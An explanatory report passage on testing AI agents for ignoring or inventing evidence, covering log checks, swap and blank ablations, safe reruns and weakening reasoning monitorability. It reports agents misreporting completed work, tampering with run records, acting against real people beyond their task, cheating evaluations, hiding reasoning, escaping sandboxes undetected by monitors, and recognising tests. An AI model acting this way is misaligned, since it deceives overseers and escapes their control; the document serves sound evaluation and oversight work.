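Requiring both tests to flag a run makes a false accusation much less likely but misses 18 of the 50 real cases, compared with 10 for the first test alone. Acting when either test flags a run misses only two but leaves far more runs to read. A team might reasonably read every run that either test flags and blame the agent only when both do.

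The 77% figure assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. A flag from the first test must not make a flag from the second more likely, either among runs that ignored the evidence or among runs that did not. Suppose 60 of the 95 false flags come from runs where the agent had good reason to doubt the tool, and both tests always flag such doubt. The second test then repeats those 60 mistakes and makes 3.5 more among the other 35 runs. With 32 real cases and 63.5 false ones, only 34% of the double flags are correct, barely better than with one test.

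Two LLM judges make poor independent tests if they receive the same reference answer. Zhang and Li's two judges came from different companies, yet their overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). A log check and a swap are more likely to fail for different reasons. The log check may flag a number that the agent rounded or converted, while the swap may count justified doubt as a failure.

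When a fault is rarer, a larger share of the flags are wrong. If only 2% of runs ignored their evidence, roughly the rate of severe misrepresentation that Transluce found, the first test would flag 16 real cases and 98 false ones, so 14% of its flags would be right. The error rates in this example are also invented. A team can estimate its own test's error rates by running the test on planted failures and having people read a sample of ordinary runs.

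### Which checks should come first?

Log checks come first because they need no extra agent runs. On every run, a program can confirm that the harness executed the calls the agent claims to have made, that the figures in the answer have a source, and that any claimed changes took place. Overstated success was the most common kind of false claim in the study of agents that admitted misreporting, so claims of completed work are good to check first.

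The agent should not be able to edit the log of its own run. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AI monitoring, reports that OpenAI found agents running GPT-6 Astra trying to tamper with their run records.

Ablation tests are better suited to a sample of tasks before deployment. The team should repeat them after changing the model, the prompt or the harness, since any of these can affect how often an agent invents or ignores results. The most important tasks to test are those the model could plausibly answer from memory and those where an error would do serious harm. Zhang and Li recommend that benchmarks include a verified blank and swap for each question.

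A small sample can reveal that a problem exists. With the rates above, each test has a 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% chance of exposing a real failure. The chance of at least one in n independent tests is:

1 − 0.96ⁿ

This reaches 95% at 74 tests. The same 74 tests would produce about seven false flags, so someone still has to read the results.

Detecting a change takes many more runs. Even with a perfect test, a team would need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. A new harness that passes 30 tests may still fail twice as often as the old one.

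People should then read the flagged runs, starting with those that could do the most harm. An LLM can help them find the relevant passages, but its judgments can be wrong or misleading, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Transect* (2026), which introduces the institute's tool for reading long agent logs. Reviewers therefore need to check the passages behind each judgment and how the automated analysis produced it. They should also read a few unflagged runs, chosen at random, to look for problems the checks missed.

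### Rerunning agents safely, and at what cost

An ablation test reruns the agent, which may take real actions each time. This is usually harmless for a search but not for a refund. An edited observation can also cause actions that were not in the original run. For example, an agent that reads a false stock level may order more goods.

AISI ran into a serious version of this problem when it tested agents' hacking abilities and gave some of them internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. Any rerun with live tools carries a similar risk, although AISI's tests were not ablation tests.

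The safest option for a tool that only returns information is to replay its recorded outputs. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, the harness needs a simulated tool or has to end the test. Tools that change something need a sandbox with its own copy of the records. The airline that He and colleagues simulated worked this way, so the blocked flight changes affected no real passengers.

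Thorough tests take a lot of computing and manual work. For most of their agents, Zhang and Li ran 18 questions on four versions of the data (original, null, blank and swap), with three repeats, for a total of 216 runs per agent. At their limit of 40 minutes per run, that is up to 144 hours of computing, though runs can go in parallel. They also built and verified each edit by hand, and they name compute and budget as the main limits on their study.

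Editing one tool reply, or replaying only the end of a run, is much cheaper but covers only one message or decision.

### What can't a good score establish?

A good score doesn't show an agent's intent or its general honesty. An agent can faithfully report an exchange rate and still falsely claim to have sent an email.

Scores are also a poor guide to how agents will behave on untested tasks. In Zhang and Li's study, the Claude agents followed 81% of swaps on questions about which cells use a gene, but only 17% on questions about how gene activity differs between conditions. The study had only three questions of the first kind and two of the second, so the exact rates are unreliable. Still, a tester who used only the first kind would have greatly overestimated how often the agents followed swaps on the second.

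Following the wrong observation can even produce a false finding. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in the task can seem to have a skill it never demonstrated. If an agent finds a leaked answer key and copies it, its answer depends on something it observed, but not on the evidence it was supposed to analyze.

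### Would training on these tests teach grounding?

A developer could reward a model for following swaps and admitting when a blank has removed the evidence. The model might learn to rely on evidence in general, or only to respond to things that look like test edits. The results so far don't show which is more likely.

Varlamov and colleagues' training experiments provide the closest evidence. Two of their methods met their standard for a successful remedy, but only on two of the four models. The experiments used short factual questions, so even the successes don't show that the training would help an agent interpret a failed experiment or review a folder of files.

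More worryingly, a model might learn to behave well only when it recognizes a test. The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether training models to be easier to oversee would carry over to deployment. One reason for doubt is training-gaming, in which a model does what training rewards but behaves differently elsewhere.

To check whether the training generalizes, a developer can leave out whole types of tools, subjects and edits, then test the model on those. For example, a model trained on swapped exchange rates should also follow changed search results and notice when a file is missing. If it improves only on exchange rates, it has probably learned the format of those examples. The training should also include tools that return wrong values, so that a model can't get a perfect score by copying every output.

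Using the same tests for training and approval would make a pass hard to interpret. A developer who trains on swaps therefore needs a separate set that is never used in training.

### When models write less of their reasoning

Many overseers also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This reasoning can reveal that an agent noticed a result, doubted it or planned to hide it, but it is becoming less dependable.

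AISI's December technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's article, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

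In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied the same two abilities: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what written reasoning contains. They expect the trend to continue and conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, though they describe both measures as imperfect proxies.

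Ablation tests may matter more when an agent's reasoning isn't available, because they don't depend on what the model writes about its thinking. But missing reasoning can also make it harder to tell an agent that had good grounds to doubt a value from one that ignored it.

Log checks don't catch everything either. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded undetected, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused, and AISI used a prerelease version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

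These findings come from tests in which the models had explicit instructions to hide or escape, and AISI gives no rate for ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own.

Behavioral tests may be losing reliability too. In 96% of episodes in one prerelease test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It is therefore more important that edited observations look like normal tool output.
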